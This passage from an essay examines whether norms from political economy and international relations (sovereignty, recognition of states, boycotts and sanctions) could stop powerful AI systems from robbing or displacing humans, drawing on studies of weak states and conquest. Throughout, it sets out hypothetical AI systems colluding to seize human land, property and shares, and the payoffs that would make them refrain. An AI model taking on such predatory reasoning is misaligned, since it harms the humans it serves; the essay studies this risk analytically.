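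The strong also must not lose too much by protecting the weak. If giving help reduced the giver's payoff by 4 instead of 1, a strong party that helped everyone would lose 24 over ten rounds and receive help worth 20, so it would do better to abandon the arrangement. It would still come out 4 ahead under a rule that the strong help only one another. By protecting humans, the five AI systems would mainly give up what they could have done with human property. That loss would shrink relative to their own wealth if the economy grew as fast as Bostrom imagined. The systems would also have to keep needing one another's help, because a system that doesn't need it loses nothing when the others refuse it.

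### Robbing one group with another's consent

The political scientist Barry Weingast offers a bleaker model. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), he asks why rulers respect citizens' rights when they could often get away with violating them. He answers that citizens have to act together to stop a ruler, and that their different positions make this hard to arrange. A ruler can exploit this by robbing one group and either leaving the other alone or giving it a share of the proceeds.

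Suppose groups A and B have 8 units each. The ruler takes 6 from A, keeps 5 and passes 1 to B. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If it succeeds, A gets its property back and both groups end with 7. B ends with 9 if it doesn't resist, so helping A would leave it 2 units worse off. A would only lose another unit by resisting alone, so it gives in too.

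The groups can protect each other if they expect to face the same ruler many times, because B might help A today so that A will help B when the ruler turns on B. Even then, they need to agree on what counts as a violation. If B thinks that A's property was never rightfully A's, or that only a seizure of B's own property would be serious, the ruler can keep them from acting together. Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had been able to move against the Whigs while the Tories supported the crown. When James II threatened the Tories too, the two parties combined against him and wrote down limits that later kings were to respect.

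Humans in the opening case are worse off than group A. The Tories had reason to value the Whigs as allies against the next king, but humans could not help one AI system against another. Humans can benefit from an alliance between the strong systems only if its terms happen to cover them.

### What decides between protection and robbery

Group B and the strong parties in Vanderschraaf's game face much the same choice, since each could save something by not helping a party in trouble. The strong parties help because they expect their peers to hold a refusal against them, while group B stays silent because it expects to gain by it. What happens to the weak therefore depends on whether the strong treat a wrong to the weak as a breach of their common rules, and on whether each is confident that the others will too.

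Enforcement also depends on how many of the strong join in the robbery. Suppose again that human property is worth 10, and that a violator loses 0.25 per round for each system that refuses to deal with it. A lone violator loses 1 per round, so δ must be at least 0.91 to restrain it. If two systems share the property equally, each gains 5 and loses 0.75 per round, so δ need only be about 0.87. Sharing makes the robbery less attractive to each violator, even though fewer systems are left to punish it. But if all five share, each gains 2 and nobody is left to punish them. Patience alone will not restrain them then. They must also value human welfare for its own sake or fear what the robbery would lead to.

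A clear public rule can make it harder for the strong to agree to rob the weak. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) studies a ruler who needs administrators to carry out human rights violations. An administrator may be willing to refuse if others will too, but not alone. When human rights laws are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does, administrators can better predict what their colleagues will refuse to do. A rule that no AI system may take human land without the owner's consent would similarly help each of the five systems predict what the others would refuse to do. A rule that they should treat humans reasonably would help much less, because each could interpret it differently.

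The parties also have to hear about violations and be able to discuss them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who promises to reward his supporters after they have won him power. Once he is secure, he has reason to cheat them, and if they foresee this, they won't fight for him. Myerson's solution is a court or council where the supporters meet, so that if the leader cheats one of them, the rest find out and can turn on him together. A strong leader can therefore gain by making himself easier to depose. But the arrangement protects only people whose support he needs, unless the council also chooses to act when someone else, such as a peasant, is wronged.

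### When self-interest makes the strong hold back

Political economists have found other reasons for powerful agents to treat weak ones tolerably. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies several of them to an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson begins with a human government strong enough to punish theft, then removes the humans' advantages one at a time.

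In the first case, the AI system buys the zinc if the threat of punishment is credible, which requires that being robbed would hurt humans more than imposing the punishment. This condition is harder to meet when the punisher is a bystander. Another AI system loses nothing when humans lose their zinc, so even a punishment that is easy to impose would hurt it more than the theft did. It would need some further reason to punish, such as a metanorm.

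Thompson next assumes that nobody can punish the AI system but that humans can move to a rival's territory. If the system steals everything now, people will leave and it will have less to take later, so it may prefer to skim, taking little enough that they stay. If it gets S by stealing, T per round by skimming and s per round after people have fled, it skims when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. This is the condition for restraint again, with S − T as the one-time gain and T − s as the loss in every later round. If S is 30, T is 12 and s is 2, the gain is 18 and the loss is 10 per round, so the system skims if δ is at least 0.64. The rival only has to take in the refugees, and it doesn't need a view about whether the theft was wrong.

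If humans cannot leave, or the AI systems collude, Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an encompassing interest in it. The ruler takes a share of what its people produce, so it loses when they produce less. Such an AI system would tax humans instead of taking everything they have, provided the same inequality as before holds. Thompson expects the system to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. That may be too hopeful if the system expects its owner to replace it or a stronger rival to take over its territory, because either expectation would lower δ.

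In the hardest case, the AI system has only one chance to deal with humans. Humans can then produce just enough for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the system pays in advance. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on late precolonial west-central Africa, where producers traded with bandits on credit. The system will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as what the system could get by ignoring humans. If trade is worth 10 to it and its next best option is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values delayed zinc at 60 per cent or more of the value of zinc today.

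Thompson concludes that full predation can occur only when nobody can credibly punish the AI system, humans cannot leave, and the system cares little about the future, all at the same time. He adds that economists have found cooperation without a state in many settings, and he cites studies of medieval traders, diamond dealers and pirates. But those people had something to offer one another, and nearly all of Thompson's cases likewise assume that humans produce something the AI system wants and will produce less if it robs them.

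The humans in the opening case mostly own things rather than make them. A field still grows crops after its owner is driven off, and the owner cannot move it to a rival's territory. A system that seized the field and farmed it might get more each year than it could have collected in tax. If so, it would have no later loss to weigh against the gain. Thompson briefly considers an AI system that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, such as by polluting, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. This would work only if the system could not simply seize what they offered.

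The protection is also weak where it applies. Skimming and taxation both take property without consent, so neither meets Bull's standard of stable possession. Thompson acknowledges that his model of a patient ruler fits slavery equally well. A patient owner would feed, educate and heal its human slaves as long as that increased what it could extract from them.

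## Why weak states survive under sovereignty norms

Thompson's patient ruler keeps its subjects alive because it can live off them. Some weak states have fared far better than those subjects, although a stronger neighbour could have taken everything they had. South Africa surrounds Lesotho and could have occupied it at any time since it became independent from Britain in 1966. Lesotho still governs itself and has its own seat at the United Nations. Countries like this are the best historical evidence that a norm can protect a party with almost no power of its own.

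### Sovereignty and recognition

A state is sovereign if its government is the highest authority within its territory and answers to no outside authority. Other states then have a duty of non-intervention, which means they must not interfere by force in its affairs without its government's consent. Only recognized states enjoy these rights.

The rule about land is the strictest. No state may lawfully seize another's territory without that state's consent, the law professor MJ Durkee explains in WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory*. Many scholars trace this ban to the United Nations Charter of 1945, but Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law* dates its absolute form to the decolonisation of the 1950s and 1960s. Under the absolute ban, a state may not annex land even if it fought for a lawful reason, such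 as self-defence.

Scholars disagree about what makes something a state. The sociologist Max Weber's criterion was a monopoly of force over a territory and its people. The legal scholar Ian Brownlie listed a defined territory, a permanent population, an effective government and independence. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) divides Brownlie's list in two. Population and effective government are empirical attributes, which an observer can check by visiting the country, while territory and independence are juridical, meaning that a country has them because other states acknowledge them.

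### States without control of their territory

Jackson and Rosberg found that none of Black Africa's forty-odd states had broken up or lost land to a neighbour against its government's wishes, although several did not meet Weber's definition of a state, which requires a monopoly of force within the country. In 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda had no such monopoly. Plotters had carried out more than 41 successful coups across 22 of the region's countries since 1958. When rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's copper-mining province in 1977, and again in 1978, President Mobutu's army could not stop them, and he had to call in foreign governments to save his regime.

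Jackson and Rosberg concluded that weak African states persisted because other states recognised them, whether or not their governments controlled their territory. Their best illustration compares Lesotho with the Transkei, one of the "homelands" that South Africa set up under apartheid and declared independent. The Transkei had as many of the practical features of a state as some recognised African countries, but only South Africa recognised it, so it had none of a state's rights. Jackson and Rosberg expected it to last about as long as apartheid, and South Africa reabsorbed it in 1994. The new democracy was restoring South African citizenship to the Transkei's people, so this was hardly a conquest. But no foreign government had to decide whether to object, whereas many would have had to if South Africa had absorbed Lesotho.

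Recognition also worked against groups that did control territory. Biafra in Nigeria and Katanga in the Congo both held large areas for a time, but neither became a state. The kingdom of Buganda, which was older than the colony of Uganda around it, declared independence in 1960, but no other state recognised it.

Jackson and Rosberg give four reasons why African states kept their borders. First, African nationalists had won their freedom colony by colony, so they came to treat the colonial borders as legitimate, however arbitrarily Europeans had drawn them. Second, most governments feared that a neighbour would arm their own separatists, and each gained from a rule against doing so. They wrote this rule into the charter of the Organisation of African Unity in 1963. Third, the United Nations and other bodies admitted the new states as full members. Fourth, outside powers rarely intervened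 without an invitation. When Somalia seized part of Ethiopia in 1977, the Soviet Union ended its support for Somalia and armed Ethiopia instead. Ethiopia drove the Somalis out with Soviet and Cuban help and stopped at the border.

Jackson and Rosberg think the weakness of African states mattered because it made governments afraid of subversion and therefore keen to uphold the sovereignty norm. Most of the states that kept the norm also needed it. They were not all too weak to conquer one another, Jackson and Rosberg argue, since Tanzania's army was strong enough to invade Uganda and overthrow its dictator, Idi Amin, in 1979.

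The norm protected governments, and their subjects often suffered as a result. Jackson and Rosberg cite one estimate that Zaire's governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 per cent of the national budget each year, while foreign support kept the state going. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports the political scientist Boaz Atzili's argument that President Mobutu could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend his borders.

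### States without land

In 2026 the United Nations further separated status from power. Rising seas could leave some island countries without territory or a permanent population, two of the four attributes on Brownlie's list. On 24 September a meeting of the General Assembly approved a Declaration on Sea Level Rise, which the Assembly formally endorsed without a vote on 12 October. The Straits Times' *UN approves resolution on dealing with rising sea levels* (2026) reports that the declaration affirms that the disappearance of one element of a state "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood".

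Anderson (2026), in *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise*, notes that the declaration presumes that island states stay members of the UN and affirms their rights over the sea even as their coasts retreat. Kiribati could therefore, in principle, lose every island and still own its fishing grounds. Its territory spans 3.5 million square kilometres, of which only 0.02 per cent is land, and ocean zones like Kiribati's fund the governments of low-lying countries.

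The presumption of continued statehood in the UN declaration on sea-level rise is encouraging for anyone who hopes that humans could keep their standing among AI systems after losing whatever first earned it. But the declaration is not legally binding and provides no new money. Matthias Nouvet points out in *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it gives no ground for the presumption, which makes it hard to know when the presumption would no longer hold, and that it omits the human causes of sea-level rise. The declaration also only encourages states to cooperate on the problem, although the International Court of Justice found in 2025 that they are legally obliged to.

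Governments therefore agreed to keep recognising the island states, but did not commit to the much harder task of stopping the flooding. The declaration has not yet been tested against a strong state that wants a drowned country's fishing grounds. AI systems could treat humans the same way. They might respect a farmer's title to a stretch of coast while the heat from their power stations helped to raise the sea over it.

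### How often states die

Lesotho and Kiribati could be lucky exceptions, so political scientists have also counted the states that did not survive. Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so the same rate per state would mean about one death a year today.

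Attempts to absorb whole countries have been rare since 1945, though North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990. Fazal's definition of state death also covers some cases in which no border moved, such as the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis, a statistical method for estimating what raises or lowers the risk of an event over time. She found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945, even when she controlled for power and alliances. A state's power was a poor predictor of whether it would survive. Location was a better predictor, as buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states.

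Fazal argues that rivals take over buffer states because each fears the other will do so first, and neither can credibly promise to leave the buffer alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it did not regain independence for more than a century.

The same trap could catch humans who live between rival AI systems. Suppose a human-owned port is worth 1 to system A, and the other systems would impose a penalty of 2 on A for seizing it. A would lose 1 by seizing the port, so it leaves the port alone. Now suppose A would lose 10 if its rival, B, got the port. If A thinks the chance of this is above 10 per cent, it does better to seize the port itself and accept the penalty. This can happen even if neither system values the port much or is hostile to its owners. A norm against seizure would remove the danger if both systems trusted it, but might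 not if both had slight doubts about it.

Fazal also found that trade gave weak states less protection than diplomatic recognition. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had commercial treaties with imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than countries in Latin America and the Middle East where those powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later conquered or annexed all three. The embassies themselves may not have protected anyone, since an empire had little reason to send an ambassador to a place it meant to take over. Even so, the pattern is evidence against relying on trade alone for protection.

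### Small pieces of territory

A state can survive and still lose land. Using new data on attempted conquests, Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that attempts on whole states had declined, while attempts on parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large territory. They now more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, a method Altman calls the fait accompli. These small seizures have not declined, and they increasingly target places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

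If a norm against taking territory were restraining states, small seizures should have become rarer along with large ones. Altman concludes that the risk of war is the main restraint, and that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the other way round. His later book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book also shows that many wars since 1945 began when a state wrongly expected to get away with a small seizure. The motives often had less to do with the land than with a leader's image, domestic politics or officers' ambitions.

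The data cannot rule out that states might have seized even more small territories without the norm. But a rule that stops only the seizures large enough to start a war would give a weaker party little comfort. If AI systems took 2 per cent of the remaining human land each year, humans would lose half of it in about 34 years, though no single year's loss would be dramatic. Much of what humans own might also be forest, desert and seabed with nobody there to defend it, the kind of territory that Altman finds conquerors prefer.

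### Whether the norm saved the weakest

Most cases before 1945 in which one state absorbed another involved entities that historians and diplomats recorded as states. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (Lemke 2025) covers a wider group in the developing world, including what Lemke calls territorial contenders, which hold territory without outside recognition. These range from rebel armies to Somaliland, which has governed itself since 1991.

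Lemke found that deaths became less likely after 1945 among unrecognised contenders, but not among recognised states in the developing world. He attributes the difference between his results and those of earlier studies to their inclusion of the developed world. His finding fits poorly with the usual account, in which the norm protects recognised states but not unrecognised contenders.

The result weakens the claim that the norm protected the weakest states, but it does not refute Jackson and Rosberg. Most African states became independent after 1945, so nobody can compare their survival as sovereign states before and after the norm arose. Jackson and Rosberg base their claim on what happened afterwards, when states that could barely govern themselves kept their borders. Still, Europe may account for a good deal of the famous fall in state deaths, because Germany and the Soviet Union had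 eliminated several countries there within a few years.

Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed Lemke's book, thinks its findings fit a rule-based international society, like Bull's, better than they fit realism, which explains survival mainly by power. But he questions the book's definition of state death, because Lemke counts some cases in which a contender replaces a government. On a stricter definition, a rebel victory might change a state's rulers without ending the state.

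It is unclear why unrecognised groups would live longer. Safe borders may let governments neglect their armies, as Atzili argued of Zaire, and those governments may then fail to defeat their own rebels. If so, the rebels survived as a side effect of a rule meant to protect recognised states, and they could lose this protection without anyone breaking the rule.

### Other explanations for the decline of conquest

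American power is one of several explanations that compete with the norm. The United States came out of the Second World War far stronger than its allies, helped to write the ban on conquest into the UN Charter, and led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Fazal notes that opposing conquest was easy for the United States because it had already completed its own. Its record was uneven. President Franklin Roosevelt objected to Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, but he was prepared to recognise Germany's conquest of Austria if that would limit war in Europe. American enforcement also explains rather little about Africa, where governments agreed on the borders themselves and settled most of their disputes through their own organisation.

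Nuclear weapons may also help explain why weak states survive. They gave the great powers a strong reason to avoid fighting one another, and therefore to avoid conquests that might draw in a rival. But they also protect a conqueror that has them. A coalition sent armies to free Kuwait, whereas Ukraine's supporters have sent it weapons and money, partly because Russia could respond to an army with nuclear missiles. The growth of trade probably helped too, since a country that can buy oil or grain has less need to conquer the land that produces it.

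Fear of war fits Altman's evidence best, because states that fear war would stop attempting large conquests but keep attempting small, safe ones. It explains less well what states do after they win a war. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956, Vietnam overran Cambodia in 1978, and Tanzania took Uganda's capital in 1979. Each replaced the government without annexing the country. A friendly government may be cheaper to run than a province, but Vietnam kept an army in Cambodia for about a decade and so paid for much of an occupation anyway. These states probably held back partly because annexation had become something states no longer did, or at least could no longer defend in public.

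The consequences stronger states would have faced for annexing weaker ones are less clear. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute with a stake in the subject, reports that the UN condemned fewer than a third of the conquests after 1945, and doubts that fear of condemnation explains why conquest was rare.

Which explanation is right matters a great deal for a society of AI systems. If no system were much stronger than the rest, none could play the part of the United States. Fear of war could take its place if the systems could badly damage one another and an attack on humans might start a war between them. A settled convention against taking land would require the least of the strong, but the evidence that it works by itself is the weakest of the three.

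### The norm without its enforcer

The United States has recently become a much less dependable enforcer, which offers a rough test of the norm against conquest. In a 2007 book, Fazal warned that violent state death could return if a change in power or preferences weakened the norm. By March 2025, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), described the norm as crumbling. It argued that other powers would be more tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia kept parts of Ukraine, especially if other states recognised the transfer.

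In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. In Chatham House's *Greenland, Venezuela, Iran* (2026), the lawyer Marc Weller found no justification for the attack in international law, and Heather Hurlburt described the reaction of America's allies as muted. The United States did not annex any of Venezuela, so the attack broke the rule against intervention but not the rule against conquest. The Soviet Union had done much the same in Hungary.

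That same month, the United States threatened to annex Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, before President Trump backed away from escalation in a speech at Davos. He may have retreated because of the norm or, equally, because of European pressure. Marion Messmer of Chatham House argued at the time that European countries had important means of pressure and should be ready to use them. Denmark also belonged to a rich and well-armed alliance, so Greenland is a poor example of a party that only a norm could protect.

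Ukraine is the most serious case, because Russia has tried to take a large part of a recognised state, and for a time seemed to want all of it. By November 2026 the United States was pressing for a settlement. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026) describes an American proposal to move the internal boundaries of Ukraine's Donetsk and Luhansk regions. President Putin could then claim full control of both regions on paper, while Ukraine would keep the cities it still held. The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026) reports that Ukraine refused, and that Russia was demanding about 5,200 square kilometres that its army had failed to capture in almost five years.

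Within days President Zelensky described another proposal, in which two American envoys suggested that Ukraine give up territory in return for NATO membership (Lucas, *Ukraine War, Day 1,725*, 2026). He said nobody had raised this before (The Irish Times, *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics*, 2026). UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a deal by January, before the start of a new Congress that might support Ukraine more strongly.

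The norm's former champion was asking a victim to sign away land. Ukraine could refuse because its army, supplied with foreign weapons, had held off Russia for years. Without that army, the norm alone would probably not have saved Ukraine in 2022. The proposed trade also shows that when a state stops trusting the norm, it may want strong allies to promise to fight in its defense.

None of these episodes has erased a recognised state, and the United States let the sea-level declaration pass in the same autumn. But two years is a short time for a norm to decay, and the United States is still powerful enough that a would-be conqueror must consider how it would respond. So far, the rule against intervention looks fragile when the strongest state breaks it, while the rule against annexation has held up somewhat better, mostly where someone could also resist.

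### What humans could expect from similar norms

Humans would start with an advantage that the African states also had, because their claims would already be recognized. Human law already defines who owns what, and AI systems that took over running the economy would inherit the existing registers and contracts. They could respect human ownership as African governments respected colonial borders, without thinking it fair or asking whether humans deserved it. The borders of human land would also be public and exact, so violations would be easy to see.

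The African governments were weak themselves, so each had reason to accept inherited borders rather than risk what a neighbour might do to it under a looser rule. The five AI systems in the opening case may lack that reason to protect weaker parties. They would want a rule protecting their own territory from one another, but they could easily write one that left humans out. African states also had a large bloc of votes in the organisations that upheld the norm. Humans would have no such bloc if only the AI systems' votes counted.

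Conquest is also harder when the conquered resist. Fazal reports that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance made this more likely. Poland could return because its people had survived. An invader usually has to govern the people it conquers, who may sabotage railways and refuse to pay taxes for generations. An AI system with no use for human workers could kill the population instead, and this could not be undone if the system later changed course.

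Trade might still make conquest pointless. If human land became a tiny part of a vast economy, AI systems could buy the little land they needed, as rich countries buy oil. This would work only if they had other places to put their factories and power stations, and they could still do damage by accident.

Even if AI systems fully upheld such norms, humans would have the kind of protection that weak states have. Jackson and Rosberg stress that international society does not protect individuals from their own governments. A human country that AI systems agreed never to enter could be as badly run as Zaire was. A rule that forbade only taking land would not stop AI systems from seizing a country's leader, as the United States did in Venezuela.

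Sovereignty would be least useful for protecting the wealth that humans hold as shares. South African soldiers would have to cross a border to take Lesotho. The humans in the opening case own shares in companies that the AI systems run, and a system could make those shares worthless by changing the companies' rules, without crossing a border.

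## Punishing violators by exclusion

If one of the five systems made human shares worthless, the others could boycott it without crossing a border either. States punish one another this way much more often than by going to war, and their past attempts give some idea of when boycotts work.

### Law without police

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, describe how a society can enforce its law without police by denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. They call this form of ostracism outcasting. Private citizens or other states, rather than officials, often carry it out.

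One example is medieval Iceland, which from 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64 had courts and a national assembly but no king, police, public prosecutors or prisons. Victims had to bring their own cases. If a victim won, the court could fine the offender three marks, banish him for three years or outlaw him for life. No one forced him to pay a fine, but if he refused he faced banishment, and if he then refused to leave he faced full outlawry. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty, and anyone who sheltered him risked outlawry too. This last rule in effect made Axelrod's metanorm, that people who fail to punish violators should themselves be punished, part of Icelandic law.

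Few Icelanders could survive in that climate without their neighbours, so exclusion was a serious threat. The law also rewarded enforcers by giving part of an outlaw's property to the person who had sued him and by allowing an outlaw to earn a pardon by killing three other outlaws. Exclusion was therefore backed by violence, and some people still preferred to feud.

A system that relies on victims to sue can protect even those too weak to enforce their own claims. The economist David Friedman pointed out in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) that an Icelander could transfer his claim to someone stronger, who would pursue it for the proceeds. Humans could similarly sell a claim against one AI system to another, which would then profit from punishing a wrong that had not harmed it. This would work only if the remaining systems accepted the court's rulings.

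Many rules also protect people whose mistreatment does not harm the other members. If a government tortures its citizens, other governments cannot usefully respond by torturing theirs. Hathaway and Shapiro show how treaties solve this problem by tying the rule to something the violator wants. A state that breaks the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can lose the right to trade in the chemicals the treaty controls. A state that defies the European Court of Human Rights can, in an extreme case, lose its membership of the Council of Europe. A rule protecting humans would similarly need to be tied to trade among the AI systems, because retaliation in kind would only hurt more humans.

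### Rogue states and stigma

A rogue state is one that other governments consider unfit for normal relations because they believe it persistently breaks basic international rules. The term has no agreed legal definition. American officials popularised it in the 1990s, mostly for hostile governments they accused of supporting terrorism or seeking weapons of mass destruction. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya as "backlash states", a term with much the same meaning. Cuba had no nuclear weapons programme, so the list reflected America's quarrels as well as the states' conduct.

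*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) uses Erving Goffman's sociology to explain how such labels work. Governments first single out a difference and name it. They then link the name to a stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and finally take away status and opportunities. The label becomes a stigma only with this last step. Adler-Nissen argues that shunning a violator also helps the other members settle their own rules, which they often disagree about beforehand.

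A stigmatised state may accept the judgement against it, as West Germany did after the Second World War. It joined Western institutions, and Germany's way of facing its past later became a model for others. Austria rejected the judgement against it in 2000, when the other fourteen members of the European Union froze political contacts with its government because a far-right party had joined it. Austrian leaders replied that they shared Europe's values and had done nothing to deserve this treatment, and some smaller members sympathised. The fourteen gave up the freeze after seven months, with the party still in office.

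Cuba turned the stigma of exclusion into a source of pride. The United States began an embargo in 1960, arranged Cuba's expulsion from the Organization of American States in 1962, and pressed its allies to stop trading with the island. Cuba presented itself as a small country defying a bully, and won support from the Soviet bloc and the Third World. Adler-Nissen observes that this strategy can make the punisher look like the violator. The UN General Assembly has called for an end to the embargo almost every year since 1992.

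In her account, a target's response depends largely on whether it shares the norm it broke and on its resources. A powerful state may ignore the shame. An AI system that gave no weight to human welfare would have little reason to feel shame, so the label would restrain it only by leading others to stop dealing with it.

### Exclusion in practice

Japan's army invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the next year set up a nominally independent state there, Manchukuo. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise gains made this way (O'Mahoney, 2018, *Denying the Spoils of War*). The League of Nations adopted the same policy, with only Japan voting against. Its members did not impose a trade embargo, so the policy cost them very little. Japan left the League and held Manchuria until the Soviet army drove it out in 1945.

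The League went further when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Fifty states imposed economic sanctions but left out oil, which Italy's army needed. Italy captured the capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July. By the end of 1938, forty-seven states had recognised the conquest.

The sanctions reduced Britain and France's trade and also put at risk the help they wanted from Italy against Germany. In December 1935, with sanctions in force, their foreign ministers agreed on a plan to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia. A public outcry killed the plan, but the two governments still wanted Italy's help. Italy badly wanted recognition of its conquest, which suggests that withholding it was a real penalty. Recognition was also something Britain could offer in a deal, and in 1938 Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain granted it in the hope of gaining Italian goodwill. Italy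 entered the war on Germany's side in 1940, and British and Ethiopian forces expelled it from Ethiopia the following year.

Rhodesia was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. No state formally recognised it. The UN Security Council imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions in 1966 and extended them to nearly all trade in 1968. South Africa kept Rhodesia supplied, as did Portugal, which then ruled neighbouring Mozambique, and for much of the 1970s the United States allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome. The Rhodesian economy grew for most of the first decade of sanctions. Zambia, which had relied on Rhodesian railways, suffered badly from the disruption. Rhodesia's position worsened after Mozambique became independent in 1975, closed the border and sheltered guerrillas. South Africa also began to press for a settlement. White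 rule ended in 1980, after fifteen years of sanctions and a long war.

South Africa is the best candidate for a success by exclusion, though it took decades. The Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963 and made it mandatory only in 1977. Hathaway and Shapiro note that Britain and France initially objected to punitive sanctions. Sports federations shut South Africa out of international competition. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew its loans, and in 1986 the US Congress banned new investment and many imports. South Africa made fuel from coal and built its own weapons, at considerable expense. The government began negotiating an end to apartheid in 1990, and the first election open to all races followed in 1994.

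Adler-Nissen says that shaming was arguably effective in South Africa. Many white South Africans thought of themselves as part of the West, so its disapproval may have hurt them more than it would have hurt people with other loyalties. But the economy depended on black workers, and strikes and protests by black South Africans had made the country hard to govern. The end of the Cold War had also removed one of the government's arguments for staying in power. Humans in the opening case could not support a boycott by the other AI systems with a strike, and they might lose income from the boycott because they own shares in the companies it would hit.

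Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Thirteen of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution against recognising a change in Crimea's status, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly then passed a similar resolution by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Russia kept Crimea despite sanctions from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international payment-messaging network. European countries gave up most of their Russian gas and paid far more for energy. But China and India bought much of the oil that Europe stopped buying, and Russia's economy shrank only slightly in 2022 and grew again in 2023. The sanctions probably made the war more expensive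 for Russia, but they did not end it.

### When states used force

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, other states tried exclusion first and then force. The Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo within four days. Iraq exported its oil through pipelines and ports that its neighbours and foreign navies could close, so the embargo stopped nearly all of its sales. Yet Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait in January 1991, when an American-led coalition attacked with the Council's approval and drove them out within six weeks. The war cost the coalition about $60 billion, and Gulf states, Japan and Germany paid most of it.

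Some American politicians and retired officers had wanted to give the embargo on Iraq more time, and nobody can show that it would have failed. But Iraq had stayed in Kuwait under heavier economic pressure than Italy ever faced, and waiting longer would have kept Kuwaitis under occupation. Armies also reversed the conquests of Manchuria and Ethiopia, and a guerrilla war helped bring down Rhodesia's government.

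### Disputed success rates

How often sanctions work depends on how much credit they deserve in cases like these. In the best-known count, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott examined 115 uses of economic sanctions since 1914. They scored each on how far the sanctioning countries got what they wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, and judged 40 successful, about a third.

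The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, about 4 per cent of the 115. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others and that in eight the target had never conceded what the sanctioning countries demanded. Six, such as trade disputes, did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, whereas she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions helped.

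For the humans in the opening case, Pape's question matters if the other AI systems are unwilling to fight, and Elliott's matters if they are willing. Both counts may understate what exclusion can do, because they cover only sanctions that were imposed and so leave out any state that kept the rules for fear of a boycott. But they may also overstate how well exclusion works for a large demand, such as giving back a conquered country, because many of the demands they include are modest.

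### Refusing to recognise a conquest

States sometimes respond to conquest only by refusing to treat the result as lawful, without even a boycott. Often they do not object at all. In preliminary work, the legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich found that the UN condemned fewer than a third of the conquests after 1945 (*International Responses to Territorial Conquest*, 2009). Among the nearly 20 completed conquests he studied, open acceptance was about as common as condemnation, and it extended even to those of Tibet and South Vietnam.

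O'Mahoney thinks non-recognition helps preserve a rule after someone breaks it, even if it does not deter conquest. When nobody enforces a broken rule, others cannot tell whether it is still a rule. By jointly and publicly refusing to accept the result, they make it common knowledge that they still hold to the rule, which makes it easier for them to act together next time. British officials and UN delegates gave this kind of reason for refusing to recognise the state that Turkey's invasion of Cyprus created. On this view, Japan's keeping Manchuria does not show that non-recognition failed.

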